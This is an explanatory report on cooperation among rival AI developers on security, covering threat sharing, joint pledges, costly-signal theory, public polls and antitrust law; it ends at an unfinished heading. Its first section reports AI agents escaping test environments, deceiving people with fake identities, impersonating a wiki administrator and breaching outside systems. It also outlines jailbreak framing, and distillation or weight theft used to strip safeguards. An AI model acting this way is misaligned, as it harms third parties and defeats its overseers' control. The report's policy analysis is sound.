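# Joint security initiatives among competing AI companies, and how outsiders can judge them

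## Why rival AI companies cooperate on security

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI models also work together to protect those models from attackers and to protect the public from harm the models could cause. A joint initiative is any cooperation on security or safety between competing AI companies, whether it lasts for years or consists of a single letter. The main participants are frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They warn one another about attackers, test one another's models and look for flaws in widely used software. Three of them are planning a body to set common standards.

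The companies do much of this work through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit with six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. The companies justify the effort by citing dangers they all face.

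### The risks they share

One threat that rival AI companies share is theft. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model where the developer can't monitor it and retrain it to drop its safeguards. Every frontier developer has such files, and an intruder who wants one company's weights has reason to want the others' too. *FMF Information Sharing*, a Frontier Model Forum page on what members tell one another, covers attempts at "unauthorized access or manipulation" of models, weaknesses in the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

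Jailbreaks are a more everyday problem. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a request for weapons advice presented as fiction. Developers train their models on overlapping data with similar methods, so a jailbreak that works on one model may also work on another. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the FMF reported that members had exchanged repositories of jailbreaks. This is indirect evidence that some jailbreaks work on more than one company's models, since members would otherwise have little reason to share them, but the FMF gave no figure for how often this happens.

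Adversarial distillation means training a model on the outputs of another company's model, at scale and against that company's terms of service. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Many people also accept it from researchers who are not trying to build a commercial competitor, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The disputed cases are much larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy, honest customer could also produce, and this helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that the copy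 may gain the original's abilities without its safety measures. If the copier then releases the model openly, anyone can use it without safeguards.

Criminals and governments can also misuse a model through ordinary access. Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of a cyberattack, from scouting a target to removing its data, and that less skilled criminals had profited from selling AI-generated ransomware. The companies also worry about bioweapons. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) describes a letter in which the three chief executives asked Congress for screening of sales of synthetic materials that could be used to make bioweapons. Much of the remedy depends on the suppliers of those materials, because an AI company's own safeguards don't cover those sales.

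The newest risk that AI companies share is that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, will act beyond their permission. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), there had been three major incidents by early September 2026 in which agents got out of their test environments and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. Some of their edits came from an account that imitated an administrator's name, with one Latin letter swapped for a near-identical Cyrillic one. In another, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* attributes breaches of outside systems to unreleased models from both OpenAI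 and Anthropic, so the problem is not confined to one developer.

The losses from these risks fall on different people. A developer whose model is stolen or copied loses its own commercial advantage. When a criminal uses a model to attack a water utility, or an agent breaks into a stranger's server, most of the damage falls on people who may never have dealt with the developer. Self-interest is therefore enough to explain why companies cooperate against copying, and outsiders can learn little from that cooperation about how hard the same companies work to prevent harm to others.

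### Why one company cannot deal with them alone

A safeguard at one company does limited good if an attacker can get the same help from another. The leading companies' models also tend to gain new abilities at about the same time. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had completed every task in CyBench, a test of how well agents find and exploit software flaws. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a version of which had solved a complex simulated hacking exercise.

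It is harder to establish how often attackers switch providers. The best public evidence concerns distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy brief from IAPS, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have each identified DeepSeek as distilling their models. The same company therefore drew on at least two providers, and each could see only its own part of the traffic.

A case from July 2026 shows how easily a user blocked by one AI model can switch to another, although here the user was the victim of an attack. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to use closed models from the leading developers to analyse a break-in, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The company then used GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to repel the attacker. About a week later, OpenAI revealed that the attacker was one of its own models, which had escaped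 from a test. The account comes from SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

The same case shows a limit of cooperation, since Z.ai is not a member of the FMF and the six members' agreements do not cover its models. On distillation, IAPS argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient, and that governments should step in.

Reputation is the other reason to cooperate. Few people know which company built which model, so an accident at one can reduce trust in all of them. This argument is common and the evidence for it is limited, but the reaction to the summer's incidents fits it. After OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many other companies signed an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the advocacy group Public Citizen published *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, which accused the signers as a group of fighting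 the safeguards the public needs. Google and Microsoft received the same criticism as the two companies whose test models had caused breaches.

But companies also have good reasons to keep quiet. A company that describes a weakness in its model gives rivals information they can use and regulators grounds to punish it. In its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the FMF acknowledges that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive position. Much of a joint initiative's design is meant to reduce these risks.

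### What members commit to

Joint initiatives differ most usefully in what they ask of their members. The table runs from the lightest commitment to the heaviest.

| Form of cooperation | What a member takes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a statement | The company puts its name to a public position and owes the other signers nothing further. | The open letter on cyber defence of August 2026 |
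| Exchanging information | The company passes on what it learns about threats and weaknesses, usually in confidence. | The FMF's agreement of March 2025 |
| Testing one another | The company lets a rival look for faults in its model. | The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 |
| Working on a shared defensive project | The company puts staff, money or access to its models into a common task. | Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives trusted defenders a model for finding and repairing software flaws |
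| Accepting common rules | The company agrees to meet standards that it cannot change alone. | The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI |

A heavier commitment is not always better, since a confidential warning that stops an attack does more good than a rulebook that nobody enforces. Initiatives also change form as they grow. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia launched with Cisco, IBM, Hugging Face and others in July 2026, began as a shared project to build open security tools. Within two weeks it had also announced plans for an information exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

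The forms of cooperation also differ in how much an outsider can see. Open letters require the least of their signers and are the easiest to inspect, since anyone can read the text and the list of names. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* lists every signer, from 1Password to Zurich Insurance. An exchange of threat information works only if most of its contents stay private.

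### From 2016 to the autumn of 2026

- **September 2016.** Amazon, DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft and other companies announce the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that develops recommendations for the responsible use of AI. Its membership extends well beyond industry, to universities and civil society groups.
- **October 2020.** Access Now, a digital rights group, resigns from the Partnership. It complains that civil society has a shrinking role there and that it has not changed the attitude of the member companies.
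- **July 2023.** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta join in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's own list of announcements.
- **July 2024.** Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Cisco, PayPal and others form the Coalition for Secure AI within OASIS, a non-profit that promotes open technical standards. A news story that techyes carries gives best practices for AI security and the securing of AI applications among its first goals.
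- **March 2025.** The FMF's members sign their agreement to exchange information.
- **April 2026.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).
- **July 2026.** Nvidia and its partners launch the Open Secure AI Alliance.
- **August 2026.** More than 100 companies sign the open letter on cyber defence, as Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, reported.
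- **September 2026.** OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three hope to launch it by early 2027.

Joint initiatives have changed in two ways over the decade. The Partnership on AI included civil society groups alongside companies, whereas the FMF admits only developers. This makes it easier for members to discuss sensitive weaknesses but harder for outsiders to learn what they discussed. The pace has also quickened, and several of the 2026 announcements came within weeks of an embarrassing incident. That timing is equally consistent with companies learning from the incident and with companies needing a public response.

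### Who has to judge, and what they must decide

Regulators and legislators now face the largest decision, whether to write binding rules or leave the matter to industry. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies behind the planned authority first wanted a body with federal oversight. They turned to one without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A legislator who believes the new body will work may see less need for a law.

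Customers must decide whether to buy a model and how much access to give it. A hospital that lets an agent into its patient records is relying on the developer's security, and may be treating the developer's membership of an alliance as a sign of that security. Insurers face a similar question when they set premiums. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating insurance risks and evaluating safety measures among the uses of incident information. An alliance's membership list doesn't give insurers comparable information.

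Security researchers who find a flaw must choose whether to bring it to a joint initiative, report it to one company or publish it. Their choice depends on whether they expect the initiative's members to fix the flaw. Journalists often have only hours to decide whether an announcement describes something that exists or something the companies plan to do. Members of the public decide whether to use these products and whether to press their representatives for more protection.

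Outsiders have poor evidence for judging these initiatives, because they see the announcements but seldom the work behind them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, called the details of how members use the Frontier Model Forum's exchange "unclear". The Forum has since published more about the exchange and claimed that shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no figures that readers could check. Disclosure of incidents can also be slow. By Moody's account, OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for many months before it became public.

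Someone who had worked with the FMF was also sceptical, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, which may not solve the problem (Li 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by The Information). This is one person's opinion, reported second-hand, but companies do have an incentive to announce joint work even if they do little of it. If outsiders believe the announcement, a company may win customers and face lighter regulation, and one that does almost nothing could get the same benefits with less work. Outsiders therefore need more than a press release to tell which companies are doing serious work.

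## When a joint announcement should change an outsider's mind, and when it does

A joint announcement is evidence of serious work only if serious companies are more likely to make it than companies that just want a good image. Knowing that a serious company would usually make such an announcement tells an outsider very little, because almost any other company would too. Two ideas from economics, cheap talk and costly signals, help here.

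### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and the listener can't verify. It can still be informative. Two friends trying to meet, for example, can believe each other about where they are because neither gains by lying. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extreme cases. The speaker can reveal everything and the listener can believe it when both want exactly the same thing, but the listener learns nothing useful when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

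Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender and a receiver whose interests partly align. The sender knows a value that the receiver doesn't, and reports only which of several ranges it falls in. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn from the report.

Suppose a developer tells a hospital how far to trust its model. The developer would like a little more trust than the model deserves, since trust brings sales, but too much could lead to an accident and a lawsuit. If the hospital took exact scores at face value, the developer would inflate every score. Broad grades such as "adequate" and "excellent" are more reliable, because overstating by a whole grade would bring more trust than the developer wants. If a developer wanted as much trust as possible, whatever the truth, it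 would always choose "excellent", and the hospital would learn nothing from the grade.

Members of a joint initiative can therefore believe one another on some subjects where the public should be more careful. A member has little reason to lie when it warns another about an attack that threatens both, but it has an obvious reason to exaggerate when it assures a legislator that its own safeguards work.

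Few corporate statements are pure cheap talk, because getting caught in a lie can hurt the company. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. Companies can move towards verifiable disclosure by being specific. If a company claims that outside testers had access to every model it released this year, one of those testers can contradict it if the claim is false. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to be deeply committed to safety.

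### Signals that are cheaper for the sincere

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how an action can inform people when words can't. In his example, an employer can't observe how able applicants are before hiring them. A less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more able worker 2. Education makes nobody more productive here, but each unit costs a less able worker 1 and a more able worker a half, counting effort as well as money.

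Now suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1 in wages, and so skips the education. A more able worker would spend only 0.75 for the same gain, and so gets it. The employer can then tell the two apart. This works for any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If the requirement is below 1, everyone meets it, and if it is above 2, nobody does.

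If education were equally burdensome for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Outsiders likewise learn about a company's security from a joint initiative only if taking part is harder for companies with bad security. The Frontier Model Forum's allocation of more than $10 million to security research may well do good, but any of its members could afford that sum whether or not it cared about security. An independent audit meets the condition because it costs a company with good security little more than the auditor's fee, but also embarrasses a company with bad security.

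In Spence's model, employers find out after hiring how productive each worker is, and correct their beliefs if education turns out to be a poor guide. An outsider who trusts a worthless AI security badge may never find out, because companies can keep failures quiet and a year without incidents may be luck. However, Spence's job seekers look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas AI companies make promises often. An outsider can therefore check how well they kept earlier ones, as several audits of past AI pledges have done.

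CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). The paper defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. It distinguishes four kinds by how the sender incurs the cost. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example of each for a joint initiative.

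| Kind of signal | How the cost falls | CSET's example from AI | Possible version in a joint initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The sender makes a public commitment and suffers if it backs down. | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | Members publish a deadline for reporting incidents. |
| Sunk costs | The sender accepts the cost from the start. | Large investments in testing facilities | Members build a shared test laboratory. |
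| Installment costs | The sender goes on paying in the future. | Sustained verification of AI systems | Members pay for outside inspections every year. |
| Reducible costs | The sender pays up front and can offset the cost by its later actions. | Investment in more interpretable models | Members pay a deposit and recover it by passing inspections. |

Joint pledges are a rather weak way of tying hands. The method depends on someone noticing a broken promise and penalizing the company responsible, and when six companies make a promise together, it may be unclear which of them broke it. Deposits, a form of reducible cost, may be more promising. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) reports experiments in which each kind of signal could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. The research comes from international relations, where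 the usual question is whether a government means its threats, so it is only suggestive for companies trying to reassure the public.

CSET also points out that openness for the sake of signalling can conflict with privacy and security. The conflict is acute for threat exchanges, because the best proof that an exchange works would be the warnings themselves, and publishing those could help attackers.

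### How far one piece of evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. An outsider starts with some odds that a group is serious, then multiplies them by the ratio of how often serious groups produce this evidence to how often image-seeking groups do. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Imagine 200 groups, of which 100 are serious about reducing risk and 100 want only a good image. An outsider who picks one at random should start with a 50% belief that it is serious. Suppose 90 of the serious groups and 80 of the image-seeking ones issue a statement of commitment to safety. Of the 170 groups with a statement, 90 are serious, so seeing a statement should raise the outsider's belief to only about 53%. Now suppose 60 of the serious groups and 10 of the image-seeking ones publish an audited report that includes unwelcome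 findings. Of the 70 groups with a report, 60 are serious, so seeing a report should raise the belief from 50% to about 86%.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Serious groups that produce it | Image-seeking groups that produce it | Belief if it appears | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of commitment | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Audited report with unwelcome findings | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

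If a group issues no statement, the probability that it is serious falls to 33%, because only 10 of the 30 silent groups are serious. Silence lowers that probability far more than a statement raises it, which helps explain why nearly every group issues one. The lack of an audited report should also lower the probability, to about 31%. This is far from proof of insincerity, since 40 of the serious groups publish no such report either, for instance because they may be too new.

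An outsider's conclusion should also depend on their starting point. Someone who began at 20% should move to about 22% after the statement and 60% after the audited report. A sceptic and an optimist can therefore read the same report correctly and still disagree.

The hardest number to estimate is the share of image-seeking groups that could produce the same evidence. If 30% of them could find a lenient auditor and report a few harmless faults, the audited report would raise an outsider's belief that the group is sincere from 50% to only 67%. Designers of an initiative should therefore focus on making its evidence hard for an insincere group to copy, for example by letting someone outside the group choose the auditor.

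Repeating a weak signal doesn't make it much stronger. If ten statements were independent pieces of evidence, they would together raise belief from 50% to about 76%. But the same press office may have written them all for the same reasons, in which case the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Similarly, the more than 100 signatures on the August 2026 letter about cyber defence count for less than 100 independent ones would, because companies found it easier to sign once others had.

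Real companies don't divide neatly into two types, because a developer may work hard to stop rivals copying its model and do much less to protect strangers from its agents. Spence noted that a characteristic may be a useful signal for some jobs and not others. Outsiders should likewise ask which problem a group is serious about, though even a group that is serious about the right one may fail to solve it.

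### Why cooperation between rivals might be good evidence

One argument for trusting joint initiatives is that rivals can spot each other's false claims. An engineer at Google can probably judge a claim about Anthropic's safeguards better than most regulators can, and Google might win customers by exposing a false one. But membership of a joint initiative doesn't guarantee that the engineer will have access to the facts or that Google will be willing to speak up. In an information exchange, members see only what the others choose to send, and confidentiality rules may stop them from repeating it. OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum throughout the long delay before the wiki incident became public, and it is unclear whether any other member knew. The argument is much stronger when rivals examine one another's models directly and publish what they find.

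Joining also requires members to give up time and some secrecy. Time is a poor signal, because a company that joins for its image can spare a week of an engineer's work about as easily as a serious one. Giving up secrecy is more informative, since a company with bad hidden faults has more to lose by letting rivals see its records. Spence's argument depends on this difference between companies. But the difference disappears if each member decides for itself what to share, because a company with something to hide can then join and attend the meetings without revealing it.

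Members can also notice when one of them stops contributing, and can respond by withholding their own information. This threat may limit free riding (taking a group's benefits while contributing little), but it helps outsiders only if they can see the results, such as a resignation. Access Now's departure from the Partnership on AI was informative partly because Access Now gave up its seat to complain. A company would find that harder, because it would have to explain to its customers why it was leaving a safety body. The lack of public resignations from an industry group is therefore weak evidence that its members are keeping their promises.

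### Why it might not be

Companies that compete for customers still share an interest in making AI look safe. If one developer exposes another's failure, some customers may switch to it, but others may lose faith in AI altogether and legislators may step in. A developer that expects the damage to spread will prefer to stay silent. Rivals do argue in public, though, about how cautious to be. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), an opinion piece, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on how his company's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's. Altman argued that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. It would be a much larger step for companies to reveal what they know about one another's failures, and outsiders would learn most from that.

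Another objection is that outsiders can't check what the group does. This is largely true of threat exchanges, which have good reason to be secretive. But an exchange could still publish how many warnings led to a fix, or let an outside assessor inspect its records and report on them. The more a group could safely reveal but doesn't, the more outsiders can reasonably count its secrecy against it.

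A joint statement can also hide a group's weakest member. The sentence "our members test their models for dangerous abilities" could be true if five companies tested thoroughly and a sixth ran one quick test. Joint totals have the same effect. Loose entry rules make the problem worse because a membership badge is most useful to the companies with the most to hide. Economists call this adverse selection, and researchers have found it in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme. Stricter rules can reduce it, although they may also keep out smaller competitors. A simpler remedy is to publish each company's results separately. Outsiders who see only group results should assume they know little about any one member.

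### Whether pledges forestall law

A pledge may also make a law less likely. If the pledge reduces risk as much as the law would have, the public may gain, because self-regulation can be quicker and cheaper. If it reduces risk much less, the public may be worse off than without the pledge.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of this contest between a firm, activists and a regulator. The firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott if no regulator is active, and to pre-empt public rules if one is. In the second case, activists keep up boycotts to make those rules more likely. The paper concludes that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

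The model also implies that pledges are worse evidence of sincerity when a law looks likely, because even a company that cares nothing about safety then has a good reason to make one. Such pledges may still reduce risk, since safety measures can work even if a company adopts them out of fear of regulation. Legislators may therefore have a reason to keep the threat of a law credible after the companies have made their pledges.

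Firms can forestall a law in this way only if their pledges make people less likely to demand one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in experiments with three groups that demand environmental regulation, namely voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by firms dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

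These results are good evidence of cause and effect, because they come from experiments. Notably, not only voters but also officials and activists responded, though one might expect people who work on a subject to be harder to satisfy. But the programmes concerned the environment, and wanting less regulation is quite different from voting against a particular bill. People may also be more suspicious of AI companies, which could make the effect smaller.

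If every company joins a programme, membership can't help anyone tell a careful company from a careless one. Yet a voter might sensibly feel less need for a law, because the programme covers the whole industry. This reasoning holds only if the programme does something. Full membership of a programme that does nothing would deserve no credit, but it might still reduce the demand for regulation.

Events in AI in the autumn of 2026 fit the theory only partly. In late September, the leaders of the frontier AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves that was supposed to be "morally binding". The pledge did not free the signatories from scrutiny. By Austin's account, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) revealed an investigation into several of them the next morning.

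The Accord also probably did not replace a strict federal law, because none seemed close. Austin describes a gridlocked Congress and a president who had threatened to use criminal and regulatory power against the companies if they tried to slow development. The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI preferred a body with federal oversight to a purely private one. This looks more like an attempt to fill a gap than to head off a law. The Authority could still delay legislation later, if legislators cite it as a reason to wait on a bill. The claim that a pledge has forestalled a law is therefore strongest when someone can name the law and show that it had a real chance of passing.

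### Whether audiences respond to costly signals

Economic theory describes how people ought to read costly signals, but they may not read them that way. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports three controlled experiments on sunk costs in a conflict setting. Senders who were randomly given high resolve, meaning a strong reason to stand firm, were more likely to pay a cost to show it, as the theory predicts. But the receivers gave way less than the senders had expected.

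*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found more support for the theory. In its survey experiment, which included members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, both sunk costs and public commitments affected how leaders and the public judged a country's resolve.

The two results are compatible. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues measured what people believed about the sender, whereas Quek measured whether receivers backed down. Someone can believe a signal and still not do what the sender hoped. Similarly, a hospital's security chief might accept that an alliance is sincere and still refuse to let its members' agents into patient records. Companies that send a costly signal may get less in return than they expect, which gives them some reason to choose less costly ones.

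### Who stands behind a label

Environmental labels are a closer comparison to AI than international conflict is. Consumers can't see whether a factory pollutes a river, just as they can't inspect an AI company's security. Governments, environmental groups and business associations sponsor these labels. Some sponsors use outside auditors, while others check compliance themselves.

Darnall, Ji and Vázquez-Brust (2016), in *Third-Party Certification, Sponsorship and Consumers’ Ecolabel Use*, analysed an online survey in which 1,278 UK consumers said how far they trusted government, environmental groups and private companies to give them credible information on climate change. The respondents also saw five labels and said how likely each was to influence what they bought in a shop.

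People who trusted government more were 31% more likely to report that labels affected their purchases, and those who trusted environmental groups more were 18% more likely. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are best read as differences in odds. People who trusted these two kinds of sponsor more were also more inclined to use their labels, and certification of the products by an outside auditor made little difference.

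The results for business labels are the most relevant to joint initiatives. People who distrusted business were 19% more inclined to buy products with the Soil Association's organic label, which requires outside certification, but no more inclined to buy products with the Mobius Loop, a business label that doesn't require it. The researchers concluded that outside certification may help business sponsors overcome distrust.

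This conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because it rests on only one certified business label and one uncertified one, which differ in many other ways. The study classes the Soil Association as a business association, but it is a registered charity, and shoppers may well think of it as an environmental group. The same distrustful people were also 19% more inclined to use the EU's energy label, which has a government sponsor and no outside certification. Perhaps people who distrust business like environmental labels more unless the labels seem to come from business alone. The study's results are consistent with a benefit from outside certification, but an experiment that changed only the certification would be much better evidence.

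Consumers also seem to have some reason to consider who sponsors a label. According to LSE Business Review's *Which eco-labels deliver what they promise?* (2018), government sponsors are more likely than industry ones to require environmental assessments and outside audits. Independent sponsors are stricter still about monitoring, and more often require outside certification and reports on how companies corrected their faults. An AI label from an industry body would therefore face more suspicion, which would be fairly reasonable on this record. The body could respond by adopting the stricter rules that independent sponsors use.

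### What polls on AI companies measure

Americans have little trust in AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% of adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026), in a survey run with Bentley University, found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement. Semafor reported that 27% of people in the same survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, but that question covers any business that uses AI, so it is weaker evidence of trust in the companies that build the models.

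But many Americans doubt the government as well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in a February survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, while 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The survey covered 5,119 adults, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

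Polls suggest that the public prefers outside rules to self-regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and only 9% opposed it. A Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites found 57% in favour of immediate federal regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that a majority (53%) thought the amount of regulation was about right only among the small group who expected AI's impact to be very positive. Many people apparently want strict rules but doubt that the government will enforce them well.

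These questions weren't directly about whether AI companies can regulate themselves, but an August 2023 YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute covered that, and 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to self-regulate. The figure is more than three years old and comes from a list by Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation. Comparing it with the 74% in the Quinnipiac poll who had little or no trust can't show a trend, because the questions differ and the YouGov figure is for voters, while Quinnipiac's is for all adults.

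The word "independent" in the Quinnipiac question is vague. Respondents may have imagined a government agency, a university laboratory or a body like the planned Standards Authority. Both the companies and critics of their new body could therefore cite the 86% in their favor. A poll that specified who would pay for the body and who would appoint its board would be more useful to both sides.

Surveys of how much people trust a company can't show whether it deserves that trust. An advertising campaign might raise trust without making anyone safer, while an honest report of a serious incident might lower trust but help other companies prevent the next one. An initiative that judged its success by such surveys would have a reason to advertise more and report fewer incidents.

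Stated trust is also an unreliable guide to what people do. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults used AI chatbots and 59% had little or no confidence in the companies, so at least 8% used chatbots despite that low confidence, and the true figure is probably much higher. Research on shopping is mixed. Darnall and colleagues cite a review of 87 studies that found a strong link between what people intended to buy and what they did later. They also cite a European survey in which only one in five environmentally minded consumers reported buying products with environmental labels.

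The polls also concern companies or their leaders in general, so they can't show whether a joint announcement changes anyone's mind. Researchers could test this with an experiment in which one group sees a joint pledge, another sees the same pledge with an outside audit, and a third sees neither. Each participant would then make a choice with real consequences, such as whether to give an AI agent access to their email. Hospital buyers, insurers and legislative staff would be especially useful participants, because their decisions affect many other people.

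## What competition law lets rivals share and agree

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what members of a joint initiative can tell and promise one another. Companies also cite it as a reason not to cooperate more, so outsiders need to know when that reason is valid.

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or jointly cut output, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Executives can go to prison for the worst offences, and private plaintiffs who win can usually collect three times their losses.

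Joint security work can break these rules even if everyone starts with good intentions. Engineers who meet to discuss an attack may also mention prices, customers or the date of the next release. A company that learns its rival won't launch before spring has less reason to hurry or to cut its prices. Members who write a security standard can also draft it so that a competitor's product fails to meet it.

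### Technical threat data

Warnings about attacks carry the least legal risk, since the internet address of a hacker's server reveals nothing about a company's prices or plans. Some companies still hesitated to exchange them in the early 2010s because lawyers had told them it might be illegal. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by people who helped shape a 2026 exemption bill, reports that the Justice Department and the FTC then issued a joint statement in April 2014 that antitrust law was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". But the statement covered only federal enforcement, so a customer or a state could still sue.

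Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, or CISA 2015. The Act lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators (signs of an attack) and defensive measures without violating antitrust law. It also exempts what companies share with the federal government from freedom-of-information laws, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Act does not protect exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

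CISA 2015 was still in force in early December 2026 only because Congress had kept renewing it for short periods. It lapsed when its original term ended on 30 September 2025. A spending law of February 2026 renewed it retroactively for one year (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), and a stopgap then extended it to 11 December. On 8 December, Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that a new House spending bill would extend it again. Banks, utilities and other industries want its protection to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

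Sharing remains legal during a lapse. The rule of reason then applies, and it should usually permit exchanges of purely technical warnings. But lawyers become more cautious. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone, a security executive at Suzu Labs, as saying that some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse. He named none of them, so it is hard to tell how common this was.

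The Act helps AI developers less than it helps banks. It clearly covers information about the tools a hacker uses to break into a server, but not a finding that a new model can help someone design a pathogen, because that involves no attack on a computer system. Distillation is harder to classify. Just Security cites a think tank's proposal that developers share account indicators, network origins and behaviour patterns to catch it, but a list of suspicious accounts can resemble a customer list.

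### Joint research

Companies that fund a laboratory or develop a safeguard together run somewhat more risk, because they might also agree to give up competing research of their own. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and widened in 1993, requires courts to judge such ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not three times as much.

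This notice also helps outsiders, because the government publishes the members' names and the venture's general aims in the Federal Register, its official journal. Filing is voluntary, so a missing notice is not a sign of wrongdoing.

Just Security argues that the procedure rarely suits AI security, because researchers often need to talk before anyone has drawn up a contract. This is a good objection when the companies need to share an urgent warning, but a much weaker one for a research fund or test programme that will run for years.

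### Common standards

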